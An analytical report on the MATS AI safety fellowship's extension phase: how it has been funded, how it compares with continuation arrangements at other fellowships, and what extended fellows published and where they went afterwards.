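Together these grants paid for 28 months of research at an average of about $7,400 a month. The highest monthly amount for a fellow was more than two and a half times the lowest, so the fund doesn't seem to have used a fixed rate. Fellows may have asked for different amounts because of where they lived, what their experiments cost or what other income they had.

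The seven grants in the table are a small sample. Only six are for the 2024 extension, for which MATS counted 30 fellows with LTFF grants. The fund's report probably lists some of the others without mentioning the extension. One such grant paid $62,150 for four months of continued work on a MATS project, twice the average monthly rate in the table. Other fellows may be among the 25 grantees who asked for anonymity or the 13 who wanted no public report.

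A stipend of $1,600 a week is about $6,900 per calendar month, a little less than the average LTFF grant. But fellows in 2024 had to pay for housing and office space out of their grants, and MATS now arranges both. If the extension pays a rate similar to the main phase, most fellows today are probably better off than those in 2024.

They also depend less on one fund's finances. Zhang and colleagues wrote that the LTFF had raised its standard for funding several times because it was short of money, with the peak around September 2023, the month the 2023 extension began. The fund also became somewhat stricter about grants for interpretability, the study of what happens inside AI models, because it thought other funders had become more interested in the field. A fellow doing good interpretability research could therefore be turned down for reasons unrelated to the project's quality.

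The LTFF still approved 30 of 42 applications (71%) from MATS fellows for the 2024 extension, compared with 19% of all the applications it received in those eleven months. If those 30 grants averaged about $30,000, like the six in the table, they cost around $900,000 in total, a sixth of everything the fund paid out in the period.

### Who pays for the extension itself

The program had office and staff costs even when fellows found their own stipends. Open Philanthropy's *Conjecture — SERI MATS Program in London* records a recommended grant of $457,380 in October 2022 to Conjecture, an AI company in London, for office space and operations support. SERI MATS was the fellowship's name while it was working with the Stanford Existential Risks Initiative. Open Philanthropy's *Conjecture — SERI MATS (2023)* records another $245,000 in April 2023 for the third cohort's extension. Calculating a cost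 per fellow from either grant would require knowing how many people continued.

In October 2024, Open Philanthropy recommended $709,567 to AI Safety Support, a charity that worked with MATS, for an extension of the programme. Good Ventures' *AI Safety Support — MATS Program Extension* states that the money would allow "up to 10 mentors and scholars" to continue their research. If it paid for ten people, that was about $71,000 each. But some of the ten were mentors, who may have cost more than fellows, and the grant description gives no duration for the funding. The grant is still the best public hint that the full cost of an extension was well above the $30,000 or so in a typical LTFF grant.

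Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) and Good Ventures, the foundation behind many of its grants, gave MATS $20.0 million in 2025, or 96% of its $20.9 million in cash donations, according to MATS. Total donations the year before were $6.2 million, about two thirds of it from Coefficient Giving. The largest payment, $11.8 million, arrived in July 2025, during the first main phase whose fellows could continue for six months without finding outside grants. MATS doesn't say which phase each donation was for, but it probably couldn't have made that change without the increase in donations.

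With funding this concentrated, the extension could end for everyone if Coefficient Giving lost interest in MATS. Under the old system, a bad season at the LTFF left some fellows without an extension. That system wasn't fully independent of the same funder either, because Open Philanthropy had matched donations to the LTFF two to one. The LTFF had, however, been distancing itself from Open Philanthropy since August 2023.

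### Extend one fellow or admit two?

A main phase takes 12 fellow-weeks. A six-month extension takes 26, about as much time as two new fellows would use in the main phase. A year-long extension takes about as much as four.

Ninety fellows who continue for six months use 2,340 fellow-weeks, enough for 195 more people to do a 12-week main phase. In summer 2026, MATS could have used that time to admit 315 of its about 2,200 applicants (14%) instead of 120 (5%). That's close to the 15% it admitted in winter 2023-24, the cohort that the 2024 extension drew from, so MATS wouldn't obviously have run out of good applicants, though the applicants of 2026 may differ from those of 2023.

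One argument for admitting more people is that a programme turning away 19 in 20 applicants can't judge those near the cutoff very accurately, so it probably rejects some who would do as well as some of those it accepts. Fellows may also learn more from a first placement than from a second. In twelve weeks, a newcomer can find out whether research suits them, meet people in the field and get a reference. A fellow who has already done this gains less from additional months in the programme, and the strongest fellows may find a job or another grant without an extension.

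Funders have other options too. Zhang and colleagues describe a grant of $40,680 for nine months of tuition on a Stanford master's course, almost the same as 26 weeks of stipend at the Winter 2027 rate. The fund's managers compared the applicant with "marginal MATS graduates" and favoured him. They thought he was better than the median MATS graduate at setting his own direction, and that a master's degree would offer more social support than independent research. Their main reservation was that he might have less relevant mentoring than an extended MATS fellow. The decision concerned one unusually strong student, but it shows that a funder who knew MATS well didn't treat another extension as the obvious use of $40,000.

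The best argument for extending fellowships instead of admitting more fellows is that research projects are slow to start. Fellows hand in their plans halfway through a 12-week main phase, so two new fellows would have a combined 12 weeks to carry them out, while one extended fellow has most of 26 weeks. Many fellows told MATS that the extension was often the only time they produced work that others could read and judge. If MATS doubled its intake and abolished the extension, it might get many more research plans but fewer finished papers.

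Mentors are also scarcer than applicants. For summer 2026, MATS announced 100 mentors for 120 fellows. With 315 fellows, each mentor would have had more than three on average. Most mentors in the winter 2023-24 survey said that even one more fellow would slow down their own projects. An extended fellow already has a project and needs fewer meetings.

MATS acknowledged that there are fewer AI safety jobs than researchers who want them, and some extended fellows were still out of work months later. Doubling the number of people who finish a main phase would increase competition for these jobs, unless more of them founded organisations or went into other fields.

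Which option is better depends on what the programme is short of. Let *V*ₑ be the value that an extension adds for one fellow, and *V*ₙ the value of a main phase for one new fellow. If an extension uses *c*ₑ units of the scarce resource and a main phase uses *c*ₙ, the extension is the better use when

*V*ₑ / *V*ₙ > *c*ₑ / *c*ₙ

| Scarce resource | Six-month extension | 12-week main phase | How many new fellows the extension must be worth |
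|---|---|---|---|
| Fellow-weeks | 26 | 12 | 2.2 |
| Stipends at the Winter 2027 rate | $41,600 | $19,200 | 2.2 |
| Mentor hours (assumed) | 13 | 12 | 1.1 |

The last row assumes one hour with the mentor every week in the main phase and every two weeks in the extension. MATS hasn't published the real frequency, but meetings are clearly less frequent in the extension. An extension has to be more than twice as valuable as a place for a newcomer if stipend money is the limit, but only slightly more valuable if mentor time is the limit.

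Comparing stipends alone probably overstates the cost of the extension relative to the main phase. For winter 2023-24, Open Philanthropy recommended $732,631 to AI Safety Support and $2,641,368 to the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, which managed MATS's finances at the time. If all of this paid for that winter's main phase, it came to about $54,000 for each of the 63 fellows, or over $5,000 a week. An extended fellow's LTFF grant was worth about $1,700 a week. These figures aren't directly comparable, because the first includes staff, housing, meals and events, while the second leaves out MATS's own costs. But the main phase is shorter and needs more of almost everything else, so a week of it probably does cost more than a week of extension.

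MATS has so far expanded both its main phase and its extensions. In 2026 it moved from two cohorts a year to three, which it said would "expand capacity", while continuing to extend most fellows for at least six months. Its donations more than tripled in a year, so it could avoid much of the choice between new fellows and extensions. It may eventually have to choose, and the decision would then concern marginal fellows, not average ones. For example, extending 60 fellows instead of 90 would free enough fellow-weeks for 65 new people. MATS would have to judge whether the 30 weakest extensions add more than those 65 main phases would, and it has published nothing on how much its weakest extensions achieve.

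## How do other AI safety fellowships continue support for selected fellows?

MATS has published more about its extension than other programmes have about theirs, but every short fellowship ends with some projects unfinished. Some programmes fund selected fellows to continue. Others have lengthened the fellowship, or leave it to mentors, employers and outside funders to take on the fellows they want.

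Pivotal runs a nine-week fellowship at LISA, the London office that hosted the MATS extension. ERA's *About the Fellowship* describes a ten-week programme in Cambridge with a follow-on called Research Scholars. The Anthropic Fellows Program matches fellows with researchers at Anthropic. Constellation, a research centre in Berkeley, runs Astra and gives its terms in *Astra Fellowship*. LASR Labs runs a 13-week programme in London in which each team of three or four writes a paper. Iliad's *PIBBSS research residency 2026* describes a residency for academics moving into AI alignment.

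These programmes partly overlap. Constellation handles applications for Anthropic's fellowship and runs the Berkeley office where Anthropic's fellows work, and some Astra mentors take part through fellowships at their own companies.

| Programme | Date of terms | Who may continue | Who decides | For how long | Who pays | Share continuing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATS extension | 2026 | fellows who apply | MATS, with the mentor's evaluation | 6 to 12 months | MATS | about 80% of applicants |
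| Pivotal, AI safety | spring 2026 | fellows with "strong projects" | – | up to 6 months | Pivotal | about 90% of applicants |
| Pivotal, biodefense | spring 2026 | fellows with "strong projects" | – | up to 2 months | Pivotal | new programme |
| ERA | autumn 2026 | "top fellows" | – | 6 months or more | ERA | – |
| Anthropic | August 2025 | fellows whose collaboration is going well | Anthropic | 4 months, after the first 2 | Anthropic | – |
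| Anthropic | January 2026 | – | – | "possible extension" after 4 months | – | – |
| Astra | September 2025 | – | – | 3 months, after the first 3 | – | – |
| Astra | April 2026 | single 5-month term | – | – | – | – |
| LASR Labs | September 2026 | no extension in the announcement | – | – | – | – |
| Iliad residency | 2026 | residents who win a grant | outside funders | 6 to 24 months | outside funders | – |

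A dash means the terms give no information or the question doesn't apply. Only MATS and Pivotal give a share, and Pivotal gives no count of people.

### Competing to continue the same project

Pivotal's extension is recent and is the most similar to that of MATS. When Pivotal advertised its summer 2025 cohort, it hoped only to "explore support" for continuing particularly strong projects. By spring 2026 it was offering up to six months of funding, mentorship and workspace, and called the extension "a substantial part of what the fellowship offers".

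Its acceptance figures have the same ambiguity as some of those from MATS. In one call for the February 2026 cohort, Pivotal reported that 70% of the fellows who *applied* for an extension got one. But in Pivotal's *9 weeks of mentored AI safety research in London*, a notice for the same cohort, the 70% refers to all recent fellows. Both can be true only if everyone applied. Suppose that 20 fellows out of 25 had applied:

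- 70% of applicants: 14 fellows, or 56% of the cohort
- 70% of all fellows: 17 or 18 fellows, or nearly 90% of applicants

The narrower claim is probably right. Ogar (2026), who reposted Pivotal's terms on a site that lists fellowships, gives the range for Pivotal's last cohorts as 70–90% "of fellows who applied". The top of that range matches the roughly 90% that Pivotal reported for its most recent cohort.

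Pivotal would have refused about 13 of the 129 alumni from its seven cohorts if all of them had applied for an extension at its present acceptance rate of 90%. It is much more selective when admitting people to the fellowship, accepting around 3% of applicants. Differences between its extended fellows and the rest therefore probably depend more on who wants to continue than on whom Pivotal turns down.

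Pivotal says it selects on the strength of the project rather than of the fellow. This favours fellows whose mentor gave them a promising question or whose first experiments happened to work. A capable fellow who spent nine weeks showing that an idea was wrong may have less to propose. If so, extended fellows would publish more than other fellows partly because they already had results worth writing up.

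The extension is shorter in Pivotal's new biodefense fellowship, which ran from August to October 2026. The main phase is also nine weeks, but Pivotal offers strong projects only up to two months of extra support. That may be enough to finish a paper or a policy brief, but it leaves little time to start something new. The 90% acceptance rate in that advertisement comes from the AI safety fellowship, so it is only a rough guide for biodefense fellows.

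ERA appears to choose people more than projects. It offers its "top fellows" full-time funded positions as research scholars for at least six months to continue their research. It advertised the same terms for its winter 2027 cohort, again without saying what share of fellows continue or how it selects them. Fellows receive £10,000 for the ten-week main phase, but ERA doesn't publish what research scholars earn.

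The number of fellows ERA counts as "top" would greatly affect how its scholars look afterwards. With perfect measurement, the best fifth of a cohort would average 1.4 standard deviations above the cohort's mean, compared with 0.35 for the best four fifths. A programme that extends only a few fellows can therefore report better results for them than one that extends nearly everyone, even if neither extension helps.

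### Renewal at the host's discretion

In its August 2025 terms, Anthropic offered a fellowship of about two months, with a possible four-month extension "based on how well the collaboration is going". Fellows would choose projects and meet mentors in mid or late October, and Anthropic would announce the extensions in mid-December. Since choosing a project would take up the first week, mentors would have at most about seven weeks of work to judge.

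Anthropic described no research plan, application or outside review for the extension. It wanted candidates who could work full-time for at least two months "and ideally 6 months", so fellows hoping for an extension had to keep their spring free before knowing whether they would get one. An extension paid about $36,000, at $2,100 a week, through an outside employer rather than Anthropic's payroll.

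This kind of renewal selects for usefulness to a particular mentor. It rewards research ability, but also getting along with the mentor, working on a topic the company still cares about, and having early results. Mentors can act quickly on things a reviewer would never see in a written plan. They can also lose a good fellow because of a bad match, and the fellow cannot appeal to anyone else.

Renewed fellows should do well on outcomes that depend on the mentor. They are likely to finish a joint paper, get a strong reference and have a better chance of a job on the same team. This would be true even if the extra four months taught them nothing, because the mentor already thought well of them in December.

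Mentors can also keep working with fellows informally. LASR Labs didn't include an extension in its winter 2027 announcement, but it reports that many alumni kept working with their supervisors. It doesn't say how many or who paid them.

### A longer programme for everyone

Anthropic has changed the planned length of its fellowship several times. It first planned a single six-month term for 10 to 15 fellows, starting in March 2025. The two-month trial came next. For the cohorts starting in May and July 2026, it offered four months "with possible extension". In its current call, for a cohort starting in January 2027, it describes a four-month term and doesn't mention an extension.

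Astra has probably moved the same way. Opportunities for Youth (2025), a site that reposts listings for such programmes, described an earlier design with research until week 12, followed by a phase of "Placement, Incubation, and Extension". Constellation's timetable for that cohort lists the programme as ending on 31 March 2026 and the extension as running from then until "Jun 31" [sic]. By April, *Astra Fellowship* (bruce, 2026), a forum post, was advertising a single five-month programme, and Constellation scheduled its new strategy and governance stream from September 2026 to February 2027.

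Constellation hasn't announced an end to Astra's separate extension. It still shows the old timetable beside the new five-month description, and its list of programmes gives the length of Astra projects as three to six months. But if every fellow gets five months, a three-month extension would be much less necessary.

A longer term needn't take more fellow time than a short one with an extension. If a share *s* of fellows continues for *E* months after a main phase of *M* months, the average stay is *M* + *sE*. It equals a fixed term of *T* months when

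*s* = (*T* − *M*) / *E*

Replacing Anthropic's two-month term and four-month extension with a fixed four-month term leaves total fellow time unchanged if half the cohort would have continued (*s* = (4 − 2)/4). For Astra, replacing a three-month term and three-month extension with a fixed five-month term leaves it unchanged if two thirds would have continued. If a larger share would have continued, the fixed term uses less fellow time.

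Fellows can plan better under a fixed term because they know when they will need their next job and don't have to earn an extension by week seven. However, the programme can't stop funding failed projects unless it has a way to end a fellowship early. It also doesn't divide fellows into extended and non-extended groups, so its published outcomes cover everyone it admitted.

LASR Labs avoids the need for an extension by putting more people on each project. Participants assess possible projects in an introductory week and state their preferences, and LASR Labs then matches them into teams of three or four. Each team has 12 weeks to write and submit a paper, or 36 to 48 person-weeks in total. A MATS fellow who continues for six months has about 32 weeks after submitting the research plan.

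More people can't always replace more time, because an experiment that fails in week ten still needs rerunning. Employers also learn less about each researcher from a paper with several main authors. But LASR Labs reports acceptances at NeurIPS, including three papers at the main conference in 2025, so 13 weeks can be enough when the project is well chosen and the team doesn't have to devise it themselves.

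### A job at the host

Some fellows don't need an extension because the people they were working with hire them. In its terms for the May and July 2026 cohorts, Anthropic reported that over 40% of earlier fellows had received a full-time offer. Its latest figure is that over 35% of past fellows have joined the company. The two figures are compatible because some people turn offers down and the latest figure may include more cohorts. Business Today's *Anthropic AI Safety Fellowship 2026* (2026) gives a range of 25% to 50% for offers.

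More than 200 people have taken part since early 2025. If the 35% figure covered all of them, at least 70 would now work at Anthropic, but the figure may exclude current fellows. Anthropic does not guarantee fellows a job.

When selecting fellows, Anthropic looks for interest in a full-time role at the company, among other traits. It tells applicants that earlier collaborations gave its teams "substantial evidence" about whom to hire. The fellowship works partly as a long job interview. Getting hired depends on ability, but also on vacancies, work authorisation and whether the fellow wants to work at an AI company.

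A host that hires many of its fellows will almost automatically have high employment figures. Those figures are harder to use as evidence of learning, because the host may have picked people it would have hired anyway. Being hired could raise or lower the number of papers a fellow publishes. New employees have more computing power and more colleagues, but their employer may move them to work that it doesn't publish.

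Astra spreads its fellows across more organisations. Constellation expects many of them to join groups that take part in the programme, and reports that over 80% of the first cohort now work full-time in AI safety. Michael Chen worked with METR, which measures what AI models can do, and joined its policy team straight afterwards. Aryan Bhatt was a fellow under Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, went on to run a team there, and now mentors in Astra. Eli Lifland and Romeo Dean began the scenario that became *AI 2027* during their fellowship and later helped found the AI Futures Project. Constellation picked these cases to attract applicants, and it doesn't say how many of the 80% work for the organisation that hosted them.

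LASR Labs claims that 90% of its alumni went on to work in AI safety or security. The two programmes may count different kinds of work over different periods, and neither explains how it treats people who didn't reply. Still, a programme can apparently report a high placement rate without an extension phase, so a high rate among extended fellows elsewhere wouldn't by itself be evidence that the extension got them their jobs.

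### A grant that the fellow has to win

Iliad advises its residents on research proposals to funders such as Open Philanthropy, Schmidt Sciences and the UK AI Security Institute, and aims to secure them independent funding for another 6 to 24 months. Unlike the grants that once paid for the MATS extension, this funding doesn't come with a place in a programme.

Here a funder favors proposals that make sense to someone who has never worked with the applicant. Fellows who have their own research direction and write well have an advantage over those who are excellent at carrying out a mentor's ideas. Working in a field that the funder currently likes also helps. But an applicant can try several funders, so one refusal doesn't end the project if another funder is interested.

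People who win such grants are more likely to become independent researchers or founders, partly because people pursuing those paths are the ones who apply. They may also take longer to appear in employment statistics than fellows hired by a host. A survey that counts only salaried jobs would therefore make this route look worse than it is, while one that counts any funded research would count every grant recipient as a success from the first day.

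### The MATS Residency

In August 2026 MATS opened applications for a new programme, the Residency, which lasts 6 to 24 months and takes up to 30 people a year. It is open to outsiders as well as former fellows. MATS says it is for experienced researchers who have a substantial body of work and want a high degree of independence.

Residents choose one of three tracks, which MATS's *Bridge, Anchor, and Incubation* sets out:

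| Track | Meant for | Length | Main review or support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bridge | experienced people moving into AI safety, or held up on the way to a job | 6 to 24 months | help with finding a position |
| Anchor | researchers who want a staff role instead of a PhD or postdoc | 1 to 2 years | review of the research after 12 months |
| Incubation | founders of new research agendas or organisations | 6 to 24 months | funding workshop after the first block of research |

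The Bridge track is the closest to an extension. Its intended applicants include professors on sabbatical, senior industry researchers and "MATS alumni temporarily unable to join a frontier lab" (a company that builds the most advanced AI models). MATS mentions timing, geography, visas and hiring cycles as possible obstacles to joining one.

Those alumni still have to apply like anyone else. MATS's *Three intake windows. Rolling start dates* lists the requirements, which include a sample of the applicant's best work, two referees and a plan for the residency. Applicants report any previous involvement with MATS, but reviewers don't assess it. Shortlisted applicants then have an interview or a paid work test. By contrast, a place in the extension depends on a mentor's evaluation and on research done in the main phase.

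Applicants to the MATS Residency need a substantial body of work, but not a PhD or a long list of publications. If their strongest work is confidential, referees can vouch for their part in it. A fellow who has just finished the main phase is unlikely to have that much work yet, while one who has completed an extension may have a finished paper. Former fellows are therefore more likely to enter the Residency after an extension than instead of one. MATS lists residents and extension participants as separate groups.

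Applicants must also answer a short question about what they would do if MATS didn't offer them a place. MATS doesn't explain how it uses the answers. It could sensibly use them to favour people who would otherwise leave safety research over those with a good job waiting, though applicants have a reason to make their alternatives sound bad. MATS also asks Bridge track applicants why the Residency is the right opportunity at this point, and advises people who mainly lack money or computing power to consider a grant instead.

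Residents have advisors but no mentor supervising them from week to week. After each block of research, typically 12 weeks, they submit a summary of their work, the evidence for it and their next objectives. A panel of MATS staff and advisors reviews the submission, according to MATS's *A program built around impact, held to a consistent standard*, and the advisors may make a recommendation on continued support. Applicants to the Incubation track must state what evidence would make them change or stop their project.

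MATS residents are paid at the level of a senior job. MATS's *A home for long-horizon AI safety research that reduces catastrophic risk* lists $155,000 to $285,000 a year, plus insurance, a pension, up to $25,000 for relocation and computing power with no preset cap. The Winter 2027 main-phase stipend would be $83,200 over a full year, so residents earn 1.9 to 3.4 times as much as fellows, although MATS also covers fellows' housing. Paying thirty residents for one year would cost $4.65 million to $8.55 million, more than the estimated $3.7 million in stipends for 90 extended fellows over six months.

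The tracks will also produce very different results if MATS follows up with residents in the usual way. An alumnus who joins the Bridge track because a visa or hiring round is delayed will probably get a job once the delay ends, whatever happens during the residency. Someone on the Anchor track may not look for a job for two years. Founders will either have an organisation or have no employer to report. A single placement rate for all residents would therefore depend mostly on how many people MATS admitted to each track.

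The first residents start in early 2027. A fellow who completed a 12-week main phase, a 12-month extension and a 24-month residency would spend more than three years at MATS, about as long as a short PhD.

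## What do extended fellows publish, and where do they go next?

Most fellows who go through the MATS extension publish at least one paper, and they do so more often than fellows from the same cohort who stop after the main phase. The raw gap is about 20 percentage points, but some of it would exist even if the extension had no effect, because the fellows who continue differ from those who stop. Surveys show no similar gap in where the two groups work, but the employment data are much worse than the publication data and could easily miss a real difference.

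MATS 5.1, in 2024, is the only extension with a detailed public account of what its fellows did afterwards. The MATS selection analysis compares extended fellows with those who didn't extend.

### The 2024 extension, five months on

Eighteen of the 36 fellows took part in a MATS follow-up about five months after the extension. The career outcomes cover only those 18, so each person accounts for almost 6 percentage points. The data on fellows' earlier plans come from an exit survey that 16 answered.

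Around 75% of fellows had finished their research and published it in some form, such as a paper, blog post or code. They were split evenly on whether they felt their output had fallen short of, met or exceeded their original goals.

MATS contradicts itself about how much of this research was peer-reviewed. In its summary, it reports that conferences accepted work from 57% of the fellows who published, which would be about 43% of the whole cohort. In the main text, it reports that 57% of the whole cohort had a peer-reviewed paper. The summary is probably right, because 8 out of 14 rounds to 57% and no whole number out of 16, 18 or 36 does. Fourteen out of 18 is also 78%, close to the "around 75%" of fellows who published. If so, 8 of the 18 fellows (44%) had a peer-reviewed paper by December 2024.

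That is a respectable result for people who were mostly new to the field a year earlier, but it is below the 77% that mentors forecast for first-author papers at top conferences within a year. Only about nine months of that year had passed, though, and some papers were probably still under review.

The follow-up found fellows in these situations:

| Situation in December 2024 | Share given by MATS | Fellows, out of 18 |
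|---|---|---|
| Independent research | 33% | 6 |
| PhD | 22% | 4 |
| Job at an established organisation | 6% in the summary, about 17% in the main text | 1 or 3 |
| Learning new skills in industry, outside AI safety | 6% | 1 |
| Co-founded a safety organisation (Decode Research) | one person | 1 |
| No paid position | 17% | 3 |

The last column adds up to 18 if three fellows had jobs at established organisations, but is two people short if only one did. The 6% and 17% may also describe different groups, because the first refers to "technical safety orgs" and the second to "established orgs". The second group could include the fellow who took a technical job at a frontier lab but didn't work on safety there.

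MATS also reported that 61% of the fellows (11 of 18) were working on AI safety full-time and another 22% (4) were doing some safety-related work. At most four people had founded or joined an organisation, so at least seven of the eleven full-time researchers were probably independent researchers or PhD students, funded by grants or university stipends rather than salaries from safety organisations.

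The remaining 17% were not working on safety, according to the main text, and the same share had no job. But one fellow was retraining outside AI safety and another had a non-safety job at a frontier lab, so either those two did some safety work on the side or some of the fellows without a job were doing unpaid safety research. The main text dates these outcomes to three months after the programme, while the rest of the retrospective says about five. Five is closer, since the extension ended on 25 July and the data run to early December.

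The larger problem is the 18 fellows who didn't take part in the follow-up. The true share working full-time on AI safety would be 81% (29 of 36) if all of them were doing so and 31% (11 of 36) if none were. Neither extreme is likely. Fellows with bad news may be less willing to answer a survey from the programme that trained them, but those with demanding new jobs may also be slow to reply. MATS wrote that the answers matched what its staff had heard informally from alumni, which is some reassurance, though those informal reports also come more from alumni who stay in touch.

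### What they had hoped to do

Almost all the fellows in the exit survey wanted to join an existing safety organisation. MATS reports that about 43% listed this as their first choice and 56% as their second, or roughly 7 and 9 people out of 16. About half rated their certainty about their plans at 7 out of 10 or higher, and the rest rated it between 3 and 6.

Few got exactly what they had planned. One fellow who wanted to start an organisation did so, and two who wanted to do a PhD started or continued one. Another who wanted to join a safety organisation got a job at one, which they said "probably only happened because of MATS". At least one other with the same aim had no job five months later.

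The results were worst for frontier labs. MATS wrote that most fellows had aimed to join one, but it found no clear case of a fellow who had planned to and then did. Several had applied without success, and at least one of them was unemployed. The fellow with the non-safety job at a lab doesn't count as a success here.

Extended fellows may still have been able to get into the labs. MATS could compare plans with outcomes only for people who had answered both surveys, and it doesn't say how many of them had applied to a lab. If eight had applied and all had failed, the true success rate could still have been as high as 31%. Five months is also short for a lab's hiring process, let alone for several attempts.

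A fellow finishing an extension today has more openings to apply for than one who finished in July 2024, but also far more competitors. In *Building & Scaling the AI Safety Research Community*, a January 2026 interview on The Cognitive Revolution podcast, MATS co-director Ryan Kidd said that Anthropic's alignment science team was tripling in size each year. He also said that the AI safety field was growing by about 25% a year and MATS applications by 40% to 70%.

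### Leaving without a job

Three of the 18 fellows in the follow-up had no paid position. MATS counted any paid role in a company, in academia or in another programme as employment, so these three didn't have a further fellowship either. MATS called this outcome "a partial failure of our offboarding processes".

It described fairly ordinary failures. Some fellows had no backup when their first plan fell through. Others struggled to move from supervised research to a job in industry, or lacked the technical skills or research experience that employers wanted. Research managers could nudge fellows to think about their careers, but the 2024 extension had no organised career planning.

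Fellows had anticipated some of this in the exit survey. At least 60% worried about whether they were technically ready, since top labs often asked for three to five years of engineering experience. A similar share were unsure whether to join a frontier lab, join a small organisation or do a PhD. Between 30% and 50% mentioned visas or a lack of openings outside the San Francisco area, and a similar share mentioned unstable funding. A few wondered whether their best realistic option was to do MATS again.

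More months of research don't solve most of these problems. A fellow who spends the extension on one project may finish with a paper but still have no engineering experience, no visa and no backup plan. But time spent on job applications delays a paper that would strengthen those applications. Former fellows advised later fellows to have concrete options before the extension ended.

MATS considered several remedies, including regular career coaching, help with job applications and an early check for fellows at risk because of visas, weak technical skills or narrow plans. It also liked the idea of alumni support groups. Fellows asked for mentoring and research management to continue after the extension, but MATS doubted this would be worth the cost. By 2026 it was listing career advice and application help among what research managers could offer. It hasn't published another follow-up like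 the one for 5.1, so it is hard to know whether fewer fellows now leave without a job.

In late 2025 MATS interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders about how to prepare people for jobs in the field. Kidd said in The Cognitive Revolution that organisations have money and want to hire, but most candidates aren't good enough to justify the time it takes to manage them. Employers look for people who can soon lead projects or manage others themselves. He said applicants need a strong piece of finished work and references from people the employer trusts, and that MATS on a CV often isn't enough without them.

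If Kidd is right, publishing during the extension should help fellows get jobs. The 2024 follow-up can't test this, because MATS doesn't report whether the three unemployed fellows had published anything.

### Papers by cohort

The best comparison of extended and non-extended fellows is a table in MATS's *Do application features predict post-program publications?*, a page of the selection analysis. The table lists fellows by their last phase. The site dates from May 2026, almost two years after 5.1 ended but only a few months after most 8.1 fellows would have completed six months.

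The gaps and their ranges are calculated from the counts in that table:

| Cohort | Stopped after the main phase, with a paper | Extended, with a paper | Raw gap (points) | Rough 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5, Winter 2023-24 | 14 of 26 (54%) | 19 of 25 (76%) | 22 | −3 to 48 |
| 6, Summer 2024 | 26 of 42 (62%) | 31 of 33 (94%) | 32 | 15 to 49 |
| 7, Winter 2024-25 | 19 of 27 (70%) | 37 of 46 (80%) | 10 | −11 to 31 |
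| 8, Summer 2025 | 10 of 21 (48%) | 47 of 75 (63%) | 15 | −9 to 39 |

Extended fellows did better in all four cohorts. Only the summer 2024 gap is clearly larger than chance alone could produce, but four gaps in the same direction are more convincing than any one of them. Chance could also explain the differences in size between the gaps, so there is little reason to look for something special about summer 2024 or something that went wrong the following winter.

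With all cohorts combined, 134 of the 179 extended fellows had a paper (74.9%), compared with 69 of the 116 other fellows (59.5%). This gap of about 15 points understates the difference within cohorts, because Summer 2025 fellows, who have had the least time to publish, make up 42% of the extended group but only 18% of the other group.

It is better to calculate the gap within each cohort first and then average the four gaps. A common way to weight them is

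*w* = *n*ₑ*n*ₘ / (*n*ₑ + *n*ₘ)

where *n*ₑ is the number of extended fellows in the cohort and *n*ₘ the number who stopped after the main phase. A cohort gets more weight when both groups are large, because its gap is then less noisy. The weights are 12.7, 18.5, 17.0 and 16.4, which gives

(12.7 × 22 + 18.5 × 32 + 17.0 × 10 + 16.4 × 15) / 64.6 ≈ 20 points

with a 95% interval of roughly 9 to 31. In other words, among every five extended fellows there is about one more with a paper than among five fellows from the same cohort who stopped.

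The table also has a row for 9.0, where 12 of 87 fellows had a paper, but no row for 9.1. Those 87 must include many people who were about to start an extension or had just started one, so they don't belong in the comparison. Counting them as non-extended fellows would produce a gap of 35 points, most of it spurious.

Counting who has published also ignores how many papers each fellow has. In the summer 2024 cohort, the median extended fellow had three papers and the median fellow who stopped had one. For summer 2025, the medians were one and zero. In the two winter cohorts, both groups had the same median, at one paper in 2023-24 and two in 2024-25. The extended group's advantage therefore comes partly from having fewer people with no papers, and the typical extended fellow published much more in only one cohort.

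Citations are a poorer guide because they take years to build up:

| Cohort | Mean citations, stopped | Mean citations, extended |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 41.7 | 45.9 |
| 6 | 33.0 | 37.8 |
| 7 | 10.3 | 18.9 |
| 8 | 0.9 | 8.3 |

Extended fellows average about 10% to 15% more citations than other fellows in the two older cohorts, and the gap is much larger in the newer ones. One possible reason is that extended fellows publish sooner, so their papers start collecting citations earlier and the others later catch up. But a single paper can skew these averages. One with 500 citations would raise the mean for 25 fellows by 20.

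### Missing fellows and shared papers

The publication data also have gaps. MATS reports 584 entries in its tracker, but the table's rows add up to 382. The most likely explanation is that each fellow who continued has one entry for the main phase and another for the extension, and the table counts only the later one. Counting the 179 extended fellows twice would bring the total to 561, leaving only 23 entries unexplained. Some of those could belong to people who came back for a second main phase.

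A more serious problem is that the table omits some fellows. The winter 2023-24 cohort had 63 fellows, 36 of whom continued, but the table lists 51, of whom 25 continued. If the labels are right, 11 extended fellows and one other are missing. The gap for that cohort could be as large as 31 points if all 11 published, and could be zero or slightly negative if none did. A tracker built by starting from papers and looking up their authors would tend to miss people without papers, but fellows could also be missing for other reasons, such as a change of field or name.

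Later cohorts look more complete. MATS's *Summer 2025* lists 98 fellows, and the table has 96 of them, including all 75 who continued. For summer 2024, the table has 75 fellows but mentors evaluated 95, so about 20 may be missing. That estimate is rough because the number of evaluations can differ from the number of fellows, as in summer 2025, which had 106 evaluations for 98 fellows. Summer 2024 also has the largest gap of any cohort and affects the overall figure most.

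Fellows often write papers together. According to MATS, fellows had co-authored over 160 papers between the start of the programme and January 2026. The table lists 215 people with at least one paper, from cohorts 5 to 9 alone. Many of them must be co-authors of the same papers, unless the tracker also includes research unconnected with MATS. If four extended fellows write one paper together, all four count as published, so the number of published fellows describes their CVs fairly but can overstate how much research the programme produced.

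Shared papers also mean that the interval of 9 to 31 points is probably somewhat too narrow. The calculation treats every fellow as a separate case, but when a team's paper fails, several fellows go without a publication at once.

Fellows can also produce useful work other than papers. A policy researcher might brief a government, and a security researcher might find a flaw that the company involved won't let them publish. Streams that produce this kind of work will look unproductive in the tracker. If their fellows are more or less likely than others to continue, this also affects the gap.

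### Where alumni work

MATS's best-known employment figure is that about 80% of alumni work in AI safety. MATS gives this figure for alumni in general, but its call for the summer 2026 cohort gives it only for those who graduated before 2025. In The Cognitive Revolution, Kidd applied it to all 446 fellows up to that point and explained that it includes independent researchers living on grants. He also thought that about 98% were employed in some capacity.

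None of these figures separates extended fellows from the rest. Counting only people who graduated before 2025 also leaves out most extended fellows, because two thirds of those in the publication table come from the two 2025 extensions. The 98% could still be consistent with three of 18 fellows being unemployed, because Kidd was speaking about every cohort since 2021, and most people who are out of work five months after a fellowship eventually find work.

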